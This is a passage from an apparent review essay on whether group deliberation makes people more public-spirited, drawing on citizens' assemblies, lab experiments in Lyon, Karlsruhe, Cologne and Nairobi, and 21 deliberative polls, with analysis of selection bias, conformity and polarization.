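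Support for building more densely in cities changed the most, rising from 28% to 60%. Across six policies, members' support changed by an average of 9 points, compared with 4 points between the two surveys of the public. Fabre and colleagues think the convention probably caused some of this difference. That seems likely for city density, but support in a group of 28 will swing more than in a sample of 1,000 even without deliberation.

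### Bolder than governments, but not necessarily less selfish

Other assemblies have also supported strong climate policies. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, compares about 490 recommendations from assemblies in Austria, France, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and Berlin with government policy. About 67% went further than government policy, and only one fell short of it. The recommendations ranged from banning domestic flights to encouraging people to live more locally.

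Governments are a poor benchmark for selfishness, though. Ministers worry about elections and lobbyists, so an assembly could be bolder than its government without being any more public-spirited than other citizens. An ambitious recommendation can also require no sacrifice from its supporters. For example, people who never fly within the country lose little from a ban on domestic flights.

Polls of the public have the opposite weakness, because respondents may approve of a measure before they think about its price. In survey experiments in the United States and Germany, Pfeffer and his colleagues told some respondents that a carbon tax would cost a household about $50 a month, and this reduced support. Assembly members usually spend long enough on a policy to notice what it would cost them, so they might be more willing to pay than poll respondents even when both groups show equal support.

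### Health juries

Citizens' juries are smaller and usually shorter than assemblies. They often advise on health spending, where members may be patients themselves. Hughes and Pollard mention a study of a citizens' panel on health priorities, in which more deliberation made participants' views easier to change in some cases and more entrenched in others. We can't infer much about self-interest from that finding without knowing which participants stood to gain.

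A juror who votes against funding a service she could use isn't always making a sacrifice. Suppose a jury of women is deciding whether the state should pay for breast screening at their age, and two jurors, Anna and Ruth, vote against it. Anna has learned that screening causes false alarms and unnecessary treatment, and she would now refuse the test even if it were free. Ruth would still like to have it, but thinks the money would save more lives elsewhere in the health service. Only Ruth is giving up something she wants. Organisers could distinguish the two by asking jurors privately whether they would take the test if the state offered it.

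If everyone on such a jury is eligible for screening, the patients who would lose funding to it are absent, so jurors have the same difficulty considering them as they do considering future generations. Organisers could run a second jury that includes these patients and compare how the eligible women vote in each.

### Who agrees to come

People who agree to spend several weekends on public problems may already care more about the public. The French convention's recruiters contacted 96,500 telephone numbers, and about 4,100 people expressed interest. They then chose members to match the population in age, sex, education, occupation and place of residence. Apouey points out in *Données brutes d'observation de la Convention citoyenne pour le climat* that a group can match the population on such characteristics and still hold quite different preferences. To try to reduce this problem, the United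 Kingdom's climate assembly also selected members by their attitude to climate change.

The French members were more trusting of other people than the public was and more favourable to climate measures, and 87% of them believed that randomly chosen citizens could deliberate productively, compared with about 30% of the public. But they answered after the convention had begun, so meeting one another may already have affected their answers. They were also slightly less keen on taking from the rich to give to the poor. They weren't simply a gathering of environmentalists, as Apouey, Douenne and Laslier (2025), in *The Convention members' opinions on climate measures*, found a variety of views on climate policy among them.

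Bias in who attends can look like a large effect of deliberation. Suppose half the public supports a measure, and supporters are twice as likely as opponents to accept an invitation. About 67% of members will then support the measure before deliberation begins. If 70% support it at the end, comparing members with the public would suggest that deliberation added 20 points, when it added about 3.

In Turku, selection bias was about as large as the biggest effect of discussion. Among invited opponents of immigration, those who stayed away scored 0.34 on regard for immigrants' views, while those who came scored 0.41. The 0.07 difference matches the rise among opponents in mixed groups. Surveying the same people before and after discussion avoids counting this difference as a change, but it doesn't show how those who stayed away would have responded. In Muradova's laboratory study, by contrast,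 people who attended were no better at taking others' perspectives than those who didn't, though an hour in a laboratory takes much less commitment than a series of weekends.

### What organisers ask members to do

Organisers also influence the outcome by how they set the task. An assembly asked *how* to cut emissions is unlikely to recommend cutting them less. Pfeffer makes this point about climate assemblies generally and adds that their members may leave out contested measures, as happened with carbon taxation in France. *Deliberating on Climate Action* describes the French convention's strong emphasis on consensus, which left little room for dissent. Involve warns that too much focus on common interests can pressure people with minority views to conform.

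In Ireland, the government chooses the topic and the prime minister nominates the chair. Ni Shuilleabhain, who chaired the 2022–23 assembly on biodiversity loss, describes the role in *Reflections from the Chair* (2026) as partly a member's and partly an overseer's. A separate team of civil servants ran the administration. The government later supported all but 10 of the assembly's recommendations. The organisers streamed every session live, so members knew the country could be watching when they spoke about the public good.

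The Satakunta assembly comes closest to a randomised test of an instruction to think about others. In groups that had imagined life in 2050, views on whether planners should think mainly of future residents moved by 0.85 points on the original 0-to-10 scale, compared with 0.77 in the other groups. The instruction seems to have added very little, although a study of 55 people could miss a moderate effect. The whole assembly was also about the year 2050, so even groups that weren't given the instruction had a strong hint to think about the future.

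A more informative experiment would vary the task. Organisers could give two randomly chosen assemblies the same experts and briefing. They could then ask one how the country should cut its emissions, and the other whether the country should do more, less or the same to cut them, and who should pay. A third group could answer the surveys without meeting. If members of both assemblies became equally willing to accept a stated cost, the wording of the task couldn't be the main cause of the change. The same design would suit an assembly on how fast to develop AI, since asking how to slow it down assumes that it should be slowed.

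## Does the change last when people choose alone and in private?

Citizens' assemblies rarely ask their members to pay for what they recommend. In laboratory games, researchers give people real money, let them talk, and then ask them in private how much they would give up for others. If people remained generous in private, that would suggest that discussion changes what they want, not just what they say.

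### Seven ways to divide the money

The most informative of these games comes from Ferreira, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2026), in *How group deliberation shapes distributional preferences*. In 2019 they brought 240 people, most of them students, to a laboratory at the University of Lyon and put them in groups of five. A random draw gave each group two rich members, one median member and two poor members, and everyone kept the same position throughout. The task was to rank seven ways of dividing money (in euros):

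| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (rich) | 26.5 | 24 | 21.5 | 19 | 16 | 14 | 11 |
| B (rich) | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13.5 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| C (median) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| D (poor) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| E (poor) | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 8 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Total | 60 | 59 | 58 | 57.5 | 57 | 56.5 | 55 |

Choosing division 7 over division 1 costs A €15.50 and B €5, and gives D €6 and E €9.50. C gets €11 in every case, so her own money isn't at stake and her ranking shows which division she thinks is best.

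The experiment went as follows:

1. Everyone ranked the seven divisions in private, without knowing that a discussion would follow.
2. The researchers gave 175 people ten minutes to talk with their group in a written chat. The other 65 learned how many members of their group had put each division first, then spent ten minutes writing alone about the reasons for and against each one.
3. Everyone ranked the divisions again, in private, for the same group.
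4. The researchers moved everyone to a new group, in the same position as before. They ranked the divisions a third time, without talking to the new members.

If the computer picked someone's ranking for payment, her first choice had a 38% chance of deciding what the group received, her second choice 24%, and so on down to zero for her last. This gave her a reason to rank honestly, though the stakes were fairly small. Reversing her ranking would cost A about €8.50 on average if the computer picked it, but each ranking had only a 1 in 30 chance of being picked, so the expected cost was about 28 cents.

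Participants in Lyon saw all the amounts on the screen from the start, so they had no hidden costs or benefits to learn about. This rules out such learning as an explanation, which was hard to do in the Texas electricity polls.

### Before the chat, after it, and with strangers

Among people who took part in the chat, the share who put full equality first rose from 46% to 65%, then fell to 55% when they ranked the divisions for a new group. The share who put the most unequal division first fell from 40% to 20%, then rose to 32%.

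These shares combine people who would pay for equality with people who would gain from it. To compare the positions, Ferreira and colleagues gave each ranking a score from 0 to 1. The seven divisions form 21 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs in which a person ranked the more equal division higher. Someone who ranked them from most unequal to most equal scores 0, and someone who did the reverse scores 1. (A note under the paper's tables has this the wrong way round.)

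| Position | Chat: before | Chat: after | Chat: new group | Essay: before | Essay: after | Essay: new group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Poor | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Everyone | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Rich members changed their rankings the most after the chat but kept the least of that change. Of the 70 who chatted, 53 began with the most unequal ranking possible, which was also the most selfish. Only 28 chose it after the chat, but 49 did when they were in a new group.

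After the chat, many rich members gave up a chance at more money in a ranking that the others would never see, so the chat did more than teach them to sound generous. But most of them wouldn't do the same for strangers in the same position as the people they had just talked to.

It is uncertain whether any of the change among the rich lasted. A test comparing each person's first and third rankings shows no clear difference (p = 0.27), but a regression comparing averages does (p = 0.04). A few people account for much of the remaining rise, which helps explain why the results differ. The number of rich members with the most equal ranking possible rose from one before the chat to five with the new group. Four people moving from 0 to 1 would raise the average of 70 people by nearly 0.06, out of a total rise of 0.08.

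Nearly all of the change lasted for median members. But they had nothing to lose from equality, so their rankings show a change in what they considered fair rather than a greater willingness to give something up for it.

Treating equality as the public good also raises a problem, because full equality shrinks the total from €60 to €55. If a benefit is just a number of euros, someone with a public-spirit weight (γ) of 1, who cares only about the average, would choose the most unequal division. The choices of the rich make more sense if an extra euro is worth more to a person who has few. Suppose each member's benefit is the square root of the euros she receives. Full equality then produces the larger total benefit, and B prefers it to division 1 once her γ passes about 0.84, and A once hers passes about 0.93. On either definition of benefit, rich members who put equality first were accepting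 less money to help people poorer than themselves.

### Loyalty, comparison and arguments

Ferreira and colleagues used the third ranking and the essay writers to divide the change among three causes: loyalty to the group (social identity), a move toward what looks admirable (social comparison), and the arguments themselves (persuasion).

People who move to a new group leave behind the members they had become attached to, but they still remember the arguments and what others chose. The drop between the second and third rankings is therefore the estimate for social identity. Essay writers knew what others had chosen but heard none of their arguments and formed no ties with them, so the change in their rankings is the estimate for social comparison. Persuasion is whatever remains. For everyone together, the calculation is roughly:

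- Total change: 0.71 − 0.52 = 0.19
- Social identity: 0.71 − 0.62 = 0.09
- Social comparison: 0.57 − 0.52 = 0.05
- Persuasion: 0.19 − 0.09 − 0.05 = 0.05

The results for each position come from regressions, so they differ slightly from what one would get by subtracting the averages above.

| Position | Total change | Social identity | Social comparison | Persuasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
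| Rich | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Median | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Poor | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Social identity accounts for almost three quarters of the change among the rich and hardly any among the median members. The split between comparison and persuasion is much less reliable. Only 13 median members wrote essays, and neither comparison nor persuasion is statistically significant by itself for any position, though the two together are.

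The calculation assumes that loyalty stops when the group changes, while the effects of arguments and comparison carry over in full. The estimate for social identity is too low if people felt some loyalty to everyone in the room, and too high if rich members who accepted an argument for equality need to hear it again before they will act on it for strangers. The median members' views barely changed (from 0.87 to 0.85), which is some evidence against the second possibility. But equality cost them nothing, so even a faint memory of the arguments might have been enough to sustain their views.

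The estimates are also right only if comparison has the same effect in both formats. Essay writers saw only a count of first choices, whereas people in the chat could read what others thought of those choices. If the chat led to more comparison, the estimate for persuasion includes the extra effect. The estimates also depend on the three causes not strengthening one another. An argument may be more convincing when it comes from someone the listener has started to like, and any part of that effect that disappears once the old group is gone would be counted as social identity.

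Ferreira and colleagues use "social identity" broadly, for any bond that forms through talking, including a feeling of having made a deal. A rich member who had told the group she would choose equality might still choose it in private because she dislikes breaking her word. But promises were rare in the chats, so promise-keeping probably explains only a small part of the change.

The chats provide some evidence of persuasion. Three assistants coded the messages and found an average of 5.5 different arguments per group for equality or fairness, but only 0.5 for a larger total. Rankings moved further toward equality in groups with more arguments for equality or fairness, at least up to about seven, and less far in groups with more arguments for a larger total. People who were already moving toward equality would also have argued for it more, so this doesn't prove that the arguments caused the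 change. The chats were also much less balanced than the briefing for a deliberative poll is meant to be.

Following the majority doesn't seem to explain the change, because groups moved toward equality whatever their typical member had wanted at the start. The random positions probably helped, because it is hard to defend an income that came from a draw. If a rich member had earned her €26.50, she might have argued harder and conceded less.

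### When the beneficiaries are not in the conversation

Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, tested how people share money with outsiders. They had 216 participants in Karlsruhe, Germany, play a dictator game, in which people divide money between themselves and others who have no say. Each participant had 10 points, worth €0.50 each, to keep or give to a local organisation that helps refugees. Participants first chose alone, then talked in groups of three through an anonymous chat and voted on how many points each member would keep, and then chose alone again.

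The researchers labelled people "selfish" if their first choice was to keep more than six points, "fair" if they kept exactly six, and "generous" if they kept fewer. They had planned to use five as the cutoff but changed it to six, the median, after seeing the first choices. Some groups contained only one type, and others were mixed.

| Participants | Number | Points kept alone | Vote in the group | Points kept alone again |
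| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish, like-minded groups | 48 | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Selfish, mixed groups | 58 | 8.81 | 6.52 | 8.45 |
| Fair, mixed groups | 24 | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.25 |
| Generous, mixed groups | 50 | 3.16 | 3.86 | 3.26 |
| Generous, like-minded groups | 36 | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |

Jachimowicz and Puppe found that selfish people in mixed groups voted to keep much less, although they write in their introduction that these people tended to keep more. Selfish people in like-minded groups also voted to keep less, even though nobody in those groups had started out generous. Selfish people in both kinds of group then returned most of the way to their first choice.

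The group vote settled the outcome for all three members, whereas the second ranking in Lyon was a private choice. Every group both talked and voted, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from the conversation and how much from having to decide together. Compromise alone could produce some of it. Suppose three people would keep 10, 10 and 7 points if they chose alone, an average of 9. If the first two give way to the third to avoid an argument, the average vote is 7, even though nobody has changed their mind.

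The results under different voting rules partly support this explanation. Half of the selfish like-minded groups had to agree unanimously or receive nothing to divide, and they voted to keep 6.8 points on average. The other half went by the median vote and kept 7.6, still well below what their members had kept when choosing alone.

### Why the return matters

The fall from 9.04 to 7.19 might have nothing to do with the group. The researchers chose these 48 people because their first choice was selfish, and some had probably kept more than they usually would, perhaps because they were in a bad mood or hadn't read the instructions carefully. Their next choice would then be less selfish on average even if they never spoke to anyone. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it affects any study that selects people for an extreme answer and then asks them again.

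The third round shows that this can't be the main explanation. If the 48 people usually kept about 7.19 points and only seemed more selfish at first because of how the researchers had selected them, they would have voted for about 7.19 in the group and kept about 7.19 when they chose alone again, since nothing would have pushed the amount back up. Instead they kept 8.58, so 1.39 of the 1.85 points by which they had become more generous disappeared as soon as they left the group.

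The other 0.46 points could reflect regression to the mean or a small lasting effect of the discussion. The difference between the first and last choices isn't statistically significant, but with 16 groups of this kind, the experiment could easily miss an effect of that size. The generous participants in like-minded groups showed no sign of regression, keeping 2.94 points at first and 2.86 at the end.

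In her dissertation, *Essays on Deliberation and Voting in Small-Groups*, Jachimowicz (2025) concludes that participants learned nothing lasting from the discussion and were following a social norm of fairness. The chats fit this interpretation. Some selfish participants hid what they had chosen alone and proposed keeping less. The first person to make a proposal often suggested an even split, whatever they had done in private. Most conversations lasted only about five minutes.

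The votes also went against Sunstein's theory of group polarization, which predicts that like-minded groups become more extreme. The selfish groups started at 9.04 out of a possible 10, so they had little room to do so. The generous groups started at 2.94 and could have gone down to zero, but they moved slightly toward the middle.

### Insiders and outsiders

The people who stood to gain from equality in Lyon took part in the chat, but the refugees in Karlsruhe did not, so loyalty to the group has opposite effects in the two games. A rich member in Lyon who grows fond of D and E has a reason to give up money for them. A participant in Karlsruhe who grows fond of her two partners has a reason to vote for keeping more, since every point that goes to the refugees is taken from her partners as well as from her.

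The selfish groups in Karlsruhe voted to keep less anyway, so loyalty is a poor explanation, and a better one is that they didn't want to look greedy. This is close to Elster's idea that an audience makes people replace selfish claims with impartial ones. Their return to selfish choices in private fits that idea.

The rich in Lyon accepted a cost when no one was watching, which fits Elster's account less well. But they gave much less to a new group of strangers, which doesn't fit the hope that discussion makes people care about everyone. A limited loyalty to the people they had talked with explains both facts.

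In each game, about a quarter of the change among people with something to lose remained at the end (0.08 of 0.31 in Lyon and 0.46 of 1.85 in Karlsruhe). The similarity between these fractions is probably a coincidence. Regression to the mean could explain all of the remaining change in Karlsruhe, but the rich essay writers in Lyon showed no such drift.

The games differ in too many other ways to show that the beneficiaries' presence caused the different results. A direct test would use the Lyon game and let the poor members join the chat in only half of the groups. If the rich became equally generous either way, loyalty to the people in the chat couldn't be the main reason.

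Both experiments also took about an hour or less, so they tested only whether a change lasts for a few minutes. A short written chat between anonymous students is a weak version of deliberation. People who spend several weekends together have more time to think about an argument and adopt it, but also more time to become attached to one another. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by bringing participants back a month later and letting them give money both to their former group and to strangers.

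### Teams that became more selfish

Studies using dictator games disagree on whether teams give more than individuals. *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?* (Doerrenberg and Feldhaus, 2023) reports that Cason and Mui (1997) found teams more generous, while Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2009) found them more selfish. More recent studies mostly found no difference.

Doerrenberg and Feldhaus point out that Cason and Mui's participants could find out afterwards who their teammate was, while participants in the 2009 experiment stayed anonymous. People may behave better when they expect to be recognised. But anonymity doesn't always make groups selfish, since the participants in Karlsruhe were anonymous too.

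In the 2009 experiment, the most selfish member had a strong influence on the team, and members tended to copy their team's choice when they later decided alone. So a group's influence can last in private and can make people less generous. One possible reason is that hearing someone defend a selfish choice makes it seem acceptable.

Doerrenberg and Feldhaus ran an experiment with 282 people in Cologne. They set aside €6 per participant for an association and let participants take up to €5 for themselves. The association lost €1.20 for every euro taken. Some people decided alone after writing a short essay. Others chatted in pairs for up to five minutes, and both members then had to enter the same amount or nobody would receive anything. Half of the participants knew the association was a local charity for children with cancer, while the other half knew only that some association would receive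 the money.

Pairs took €3.12 per person and individuals took €2.92, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone could then give away part of their €4 attendance fee, in private and without further discussion. People who had decided in pairs gave an average of €0.49, while those who had decided alone gave €0.30. The difference was concentrated among those who knew that the charity helped children with cancer (€0.77 against €0.44).

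The pairs' later gifts could be evidence that talking makes people more generous toward outsiders even after the conversation ends, but Doerrenberg and Feldhaus explain them by what they call *moral balancing*. Someone who wanted to take €1 from the charity but had to agree to €3 may give some of it back later. A person who decided alone had already done what she wanted, so she had nothing to make up for. On this explanation, the pairs' later gifts came from people who were already generous before they talked.

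The chats offer some support for moral balancing. Of the 190 people in pairs, 29 had first proposed taking less than their pair eventually took, and they gave €1.05 on average. The 28 who had first proposed taking more gave an average of €0.18. But this pattern could also arise if generous people give more whenever they have the chance. And the 133 people whose first proposal matched the final amount gave €0.44 on average, more than the €0.30 people gave after deciding alone, so moral balancing may not be the whole explanation.

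Part of the statistical evidence for the difference is also weaker than it looks. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus treat each pair's average donation as a single observation in one of their tests. A pair's average is zero only if neither member gives anything, so zeros are rarer among pairs than among individuals even if everyone is equally generous. However, a regression on individual donations also finds a difference.

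### Working for a shared fund

Mendelberg cautioned that talking may raise cooperation in social dilemmas only by attaching people to their group. The rich in Lyon behaved as one would expect if she is right.

In *Deliberation improves collective decisions*, Grillos (2019) used a social dilemma to separate deliberation's effect on decisions from its effect on effort. She recruited 570 people in Nairobi, mainly from the low-income settlement of Kibera, and put them in teams of five. Each team worked for ten minutes on one of three tasks, such as counting letters, and every correct answer earned 5 Kenyan shillings for a fund the team shared equally. Some teams chose their task by majority vote, some had to give reasons, discuss the options and reach a consensus, and the rest were assigned a task at random.

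Choosing the task and working at it are different tests. A selfish member wants the team to pick whichever task earns the most, because she gets a fifth of the fund. Effort is another matter. Suppose one more correct answer takes effort that she would value at 2 shillings. She gets 1 shilling back, so she loses 1. The average member gains 1 shilling and bears a fifth of the effort cost, 0.4, for a net gain of 0.6. She will therefore make the effort only if

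(1 − γ) × (−1) + γ × 0.6 > 0

which requires a γ above about 0.63. If discussion raises γ, people should work harder at the same task.

People in teams that deliberated completed about five more tasks each than people in teams given a random task, who completed roughly 45. Most of this difference came from choosing a better task. More than 65% of the deliberating teams worked on the task at which their members had earned the most in practice rounds, compared with fewer than 40% of the voting teams and about 30% of the teams given a random task. After Grillos adjusted for how good people already were at their team's task, the remaining difference in effort was not statistically significant.

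Deliberation's advantage over voting was largest when most members initially preferred a task that wasn't the best one for the team. In those cases, deliberating teams found the best task 9 times out of 15, compared with 4 out of 18 for voting teams. Members could tell one another how they had done in practice, which their teammates could not have known otherwise. This is good evidence that discussion helps people pool information, but choosing the best task required no sacrifice from anyone.

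Deliberation may have led some people to work harder. About 31% of those who deliberated switched to preferring the task their team had chosen, compared with fewer than 20% in the other teams. People who switched also put in more effort. Grillos estimates that deliberation added 0.42 tasks per person through this change of preference, with a range of 0.03 to 1.00. But she couldn't randomly assign who would switch, and the estimated effect would disappear if a fairly weak unmeasured trait made people both easier to persuade and harder-working. People who come to enjoy a task may also work harder at it for their own sake.

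The experiment may have been poorly suited to detecting γ. Participants had little else to do for those ten minutes, so making an effort meant giving up little. They were also unusually cooperative to begin with, and in a separate game more than 70% gave at least half of their money to a common pool.

### Thinking alone

Having time to think could explain some of what looks like an effect of discussion. In *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares*, Capraro, Corgnet and colleagues (2016) use "deliberation" to mean thinking alone. They asked people in the United States and India to make six simple choices about dividing real money with an anonymous stranger. They controlled the timing for 316 people, requiring some to decide within five seconds and the rest to wait at least fifteen.

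Participants who waited were more likely to favour the largest total, regardless of who received it. They were less likely to choose equal shares when that reduced the total, or to reduce the total to come out ahead of the stranger, but the evidence for each of these two differences depended on how the researchers classified the choices. Waiting had no clear effect on how many people maximised their own payment, though it may have made this slightly more common among the 100 participants who were new to such experiments (p = 0.06).

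Capraro and colleagues also measured people's habit of stopping to think, using a test of questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Among 192 people who had no time limit, those with higher scores also cared more about the total and less about relative shares. They were also slightly more likely to be self-interested, though this result was again borderline.

Solitary reflection and group discussion therefore seem to push people toward different ideas of the public good. In the formula for γ, perfect public spirit means favouring the largest total regardless of who gets it, at least if benefits are measured in money. The Lyon chats moved people away from the largest total and toward equality. A researcher who measured public spirit by the total would conclude that thinking alone had improved people's choices and talking had worsened them, while one who measured it by what the poorest receive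 might conclude the opposite.

The comparison isn't exact, since fifteen seconds is a very short time to reflect. The Lyon essay writers had ten minutes, and their median members moved toward equality, from 0.56 to 0.71. But they also knew what the others in their group had chosen, and the instructions encouraged them to consider different points of view. No one in that experiment wrote an essay without knowing the others' choices, so the estimate for social comparison also includes any effect of reflection.

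The essay made almost no difference to the rich members. Their average score went from 0.08 to 0.12 and then to 0.06, although they had spent ten minutes writing about the arguments and knew how many people in their group wanted an equal division. Among rich members who chatted for the same ten minutes, with the same money at stake, the average rose to 0.39. Reflection alone was not enough to make the rich accept a cost, even for a few minutes.

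## Do polarization, conformity or dominant speakers explain the changes?

Talking changed the rich players in Lyon more than thinking alone did. Good arguments could explain this, but so could pressure to agree, a one-sided conversation or a few confident speakers. Such influences have clearly changed the outcome in experiments where groups were like-minded or had to reach a verdict. They seem much weaker in deliberative polls, but a discussion without them can still favour the people taking part.

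### Like-minded cities and mock juries

The best-known evidence for polarization comes from a Colorado study, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007). In the study, 63 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, always with people from their own city. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. An earlier version of the paper (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie, 2006) also reported that the gap between the cities widened and that people within each group disagreed less.

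This counts against the view that discussion by itself turns people toward a shared public good. If talking about global warming had made everyone give more weight to the people it harms, Colorado Springs would probably have moved in the same direction as Boulder. The conservatives may also have been thinking of the public, such as workers who would lose their jobs under a climate treaty. But people in each city probably heard mostly one side's account of what the public needs.

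Mock juries show a different kind of shift. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 juries with over 3,000 jury-eligible members in total. Jurors first judged alone how much money to award, then agreed on a sum as a jury. The agreed sum was systematically higher than the median juror's initial award.

Averaging could explain some of this. Suppose six jurors would award $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $300,000 and $1 million. The median is $150,000, but if they settle on the average, they will award $275,000. Schkade and colleagues instead point to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade jurors more than arguments for a lower one. When jurors rated how severely to punish on a scale, without naming a sum, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as Sunstein's theory predicts.

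Jurors spend a defendant's money, so we can't infer their own generosity from a higher award. But the same asymmetry could produce what looks like a rise in public spirit. In a group discussing aid for flood victims, someone who argues for giving less risks sounding mean, so stated offers might rise in every group even if nobody cared more about the victims. This can't be the whole explanation for the Texas electricity polls, though, because the highest offers fell.

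### Who speaks and what the group decides

To study gender and influence for *The Silent Sex* (2014), the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg put 470 people in small groups that had to decide how much income to redistribute to their poorest members. They varied how many women each group contained and whether it decided by majority or unanimously. According to the account in the *American Journal of Political Science*, women were at a disadvantage under majority rule but not under unanimity. Karpowitz and Mendelberg think majority rule encourages people to compete, while requiring unanimity encourages them to look for agreement.

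Women's disadvantage under majority rule faded when they were in the majority. They then spoke more about the needs of the poor, and their groups made more generous decisions. So a group's idea of the public good can depend on who feels able to speak.

Majority voting can produce a similar pattern even if no one influences anyone else. Suppose women privately want a minimum income of 20 and men want 12. A group with three women and two men will vote for 20, and a group with one woman and four men will vote for 12. To detect influence, researchers have to compare each group's decision with what its members wanted beforehand. If the group with three women settles on 15, the men probably had more than their share of influence.

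### Three measures of distortion

*Deliberative Distortions* applies this before-and-after comparison to 21 deliberative polls. Fishkin, Luskin and two co-authors put every policy opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and calculated three numbers for each small group on each issue.

- **Homogenization** is the fall in spread within the group: *H* = *s*₁ − *s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of members' opinions before and after.
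- **Polarization** is movement of the group's average toward the nearer end of the scale: *P* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *S*. Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the averages before and after, and *S* is 1 if the group began above 0.5 and −1 if it began below.
- **Domination** is movement of the group's average toward its advantaged members' starting view: *D* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁) × *R*. *R* is 1 if the advantaged members' average began above the group's and −1 if it began below.

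A negative score means movement the other way. The researchers counted men, people with above-median education and people with above-median incomes as advantaged. They also calculated *D* for people with all three advantages.

Suppose a group discusses a flood scheme, with 1 meaning full support. Its average rises from 0.60 to 0.66, its spread falls from 0.30 to 0.27, and its advantaged members began at 0.65. Then

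- *H* = 0.30 − 0.27 = 0.03
- *P* = (0.66 − 0.60) × 1 = 0.06
- *D* = (0.66 − 0.60) × 1 = 0.06

The same rise of 0.06 counts as both polarization and domination, although the group ended up slightly beyond where its advantaged members had started. If those members had started at 0.55, *D* would be −0.06, even though the group would have reached the same conclusion.

We can't tell from these numbers why the group moved. Everyone may have learned that the barrier was cheaper than they thought, or come to care more about the families by the river. The measures are informative only when researchers have many groups with different starting points. This table compares two possible effects of discussion on groups that start on opposite sides of the midpoint.

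| | Everyone becomes more supportive | Groups polarize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups that start at 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Groups that start at 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Average opinion afterwards | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Average polarization score | 0 | 0.06 |

Looking only at the groups that start at 0.60, we couldn't tell these two effects apart.

### The results from 21 polls

The data cover 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, giving 2,601 group-issue pairs. Eleven of the polls took place in the United States, five in Britain and the rest in the EU, Bulgaria, China and Australia.

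| Measure | Share of pairs with a positive score | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men | 44.7% to 48.5% | 0.008 |
| Domination by the better educated | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.013 |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 44.7% to 48.5% | Less than 0.0005 |
| Domination by people with all three advantages | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 |

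(The four figures for how often domination occurred all fall within the range shown.)

Groups converged somewhat more often than they spread out, but the average reduction in spread was small. It was less than the reduction of about 0.015 that would occur in a typical group of twenty if one person at each end of the scale moved 0.1 closer to the middle. Groups also moved away from the nearer extreme a little more often than toward it.

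The averages are close to zero because movements in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual answers changed by an average of 0.20, and group averages moved by about 0.09 in one direction or the other. Polarization occurred in 45% of the pairs, and in some of them it was considerable. The cancellation is therefore much less reassuring for someone who relies on one group than for someone who combines the answers of twenty.

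Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other, whether advantage was defined by gender, education or income, and the advantaged moved slightly further. Alice Siu found in an earlier analysis that both groups spoke for about the same length of time. These findings are good evidence against Lynn Sanders's fear that higher-status people routinely get their way, at least in this format.

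*Deliberative Distortions* interprets the small scores as a sign that participants mostly weighed the merits. It argues that social pressure should push all three scores well above zero, whereas there is no reason to expect weighing arguments to move people toward the extremes more than away from them. It also suggests that the slight moderation may be undoing some of the polarization people bring from the outside world.

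That interpretation is plausible, but two effects could have partly offset each other. If good arguments moved groups 0.05 toward the middle while social pressure moved them 0.03 toward the extremes, the polarization score would be −0.02, close to the one found. Researchers can't measure the two effects separately because nobody knows what participants would think with unlimited time and information.

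Careless answers could also hide some polarization. Suppose a group's real average is 0.50, but the first survey records 0.55 and the second records 0.50. The group seems to have moderated by 0.05, and it would seem to have moderated by the same amount if the first survey had recorded 0.45. Random error therefore lowers the polarization score for groups near the middle, and an average of −0.022 is small enough that this could matter.

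### Conformity in an EU-wide poll

The fall in spread suggests that conformity was weak in these polls. Conformity also does not easily explain a general shift in opinion. If five people at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 on a 10-point scale all adopt the average view, the average is still 5. It changes only if the people who conform are mostly on one side. For example, four people at 7 and one at 2 average 6, which rises to 7 if the person at 2 joins the others.

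A poll held near Brussels in 2009 allowed a more direct test. David Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, compares 348 people from across the EU who attended for three days with 729 who didn't. Attendees became more favourable to immigrants and more willing to fight climate change at the expense of economic growth. Two months later, their average on the climate question had risen from 5.87 to 6.32 out of 10, compared with 5.56 to 5.80 among non-attendees.

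Attenders talked in 25 groups. If people conform to their group, someone who starts at 8 on the climate question should come down further in a group that averages 4 than in one that averages 7. Sanders looked for this pattern in eight attitudes, separately for people who began above and below their group's average. He found it only among people who had rated immigration as a more serious problem than the rest of their group did. On the seriousness of climate change, people who began above their group's average moved further away from it.

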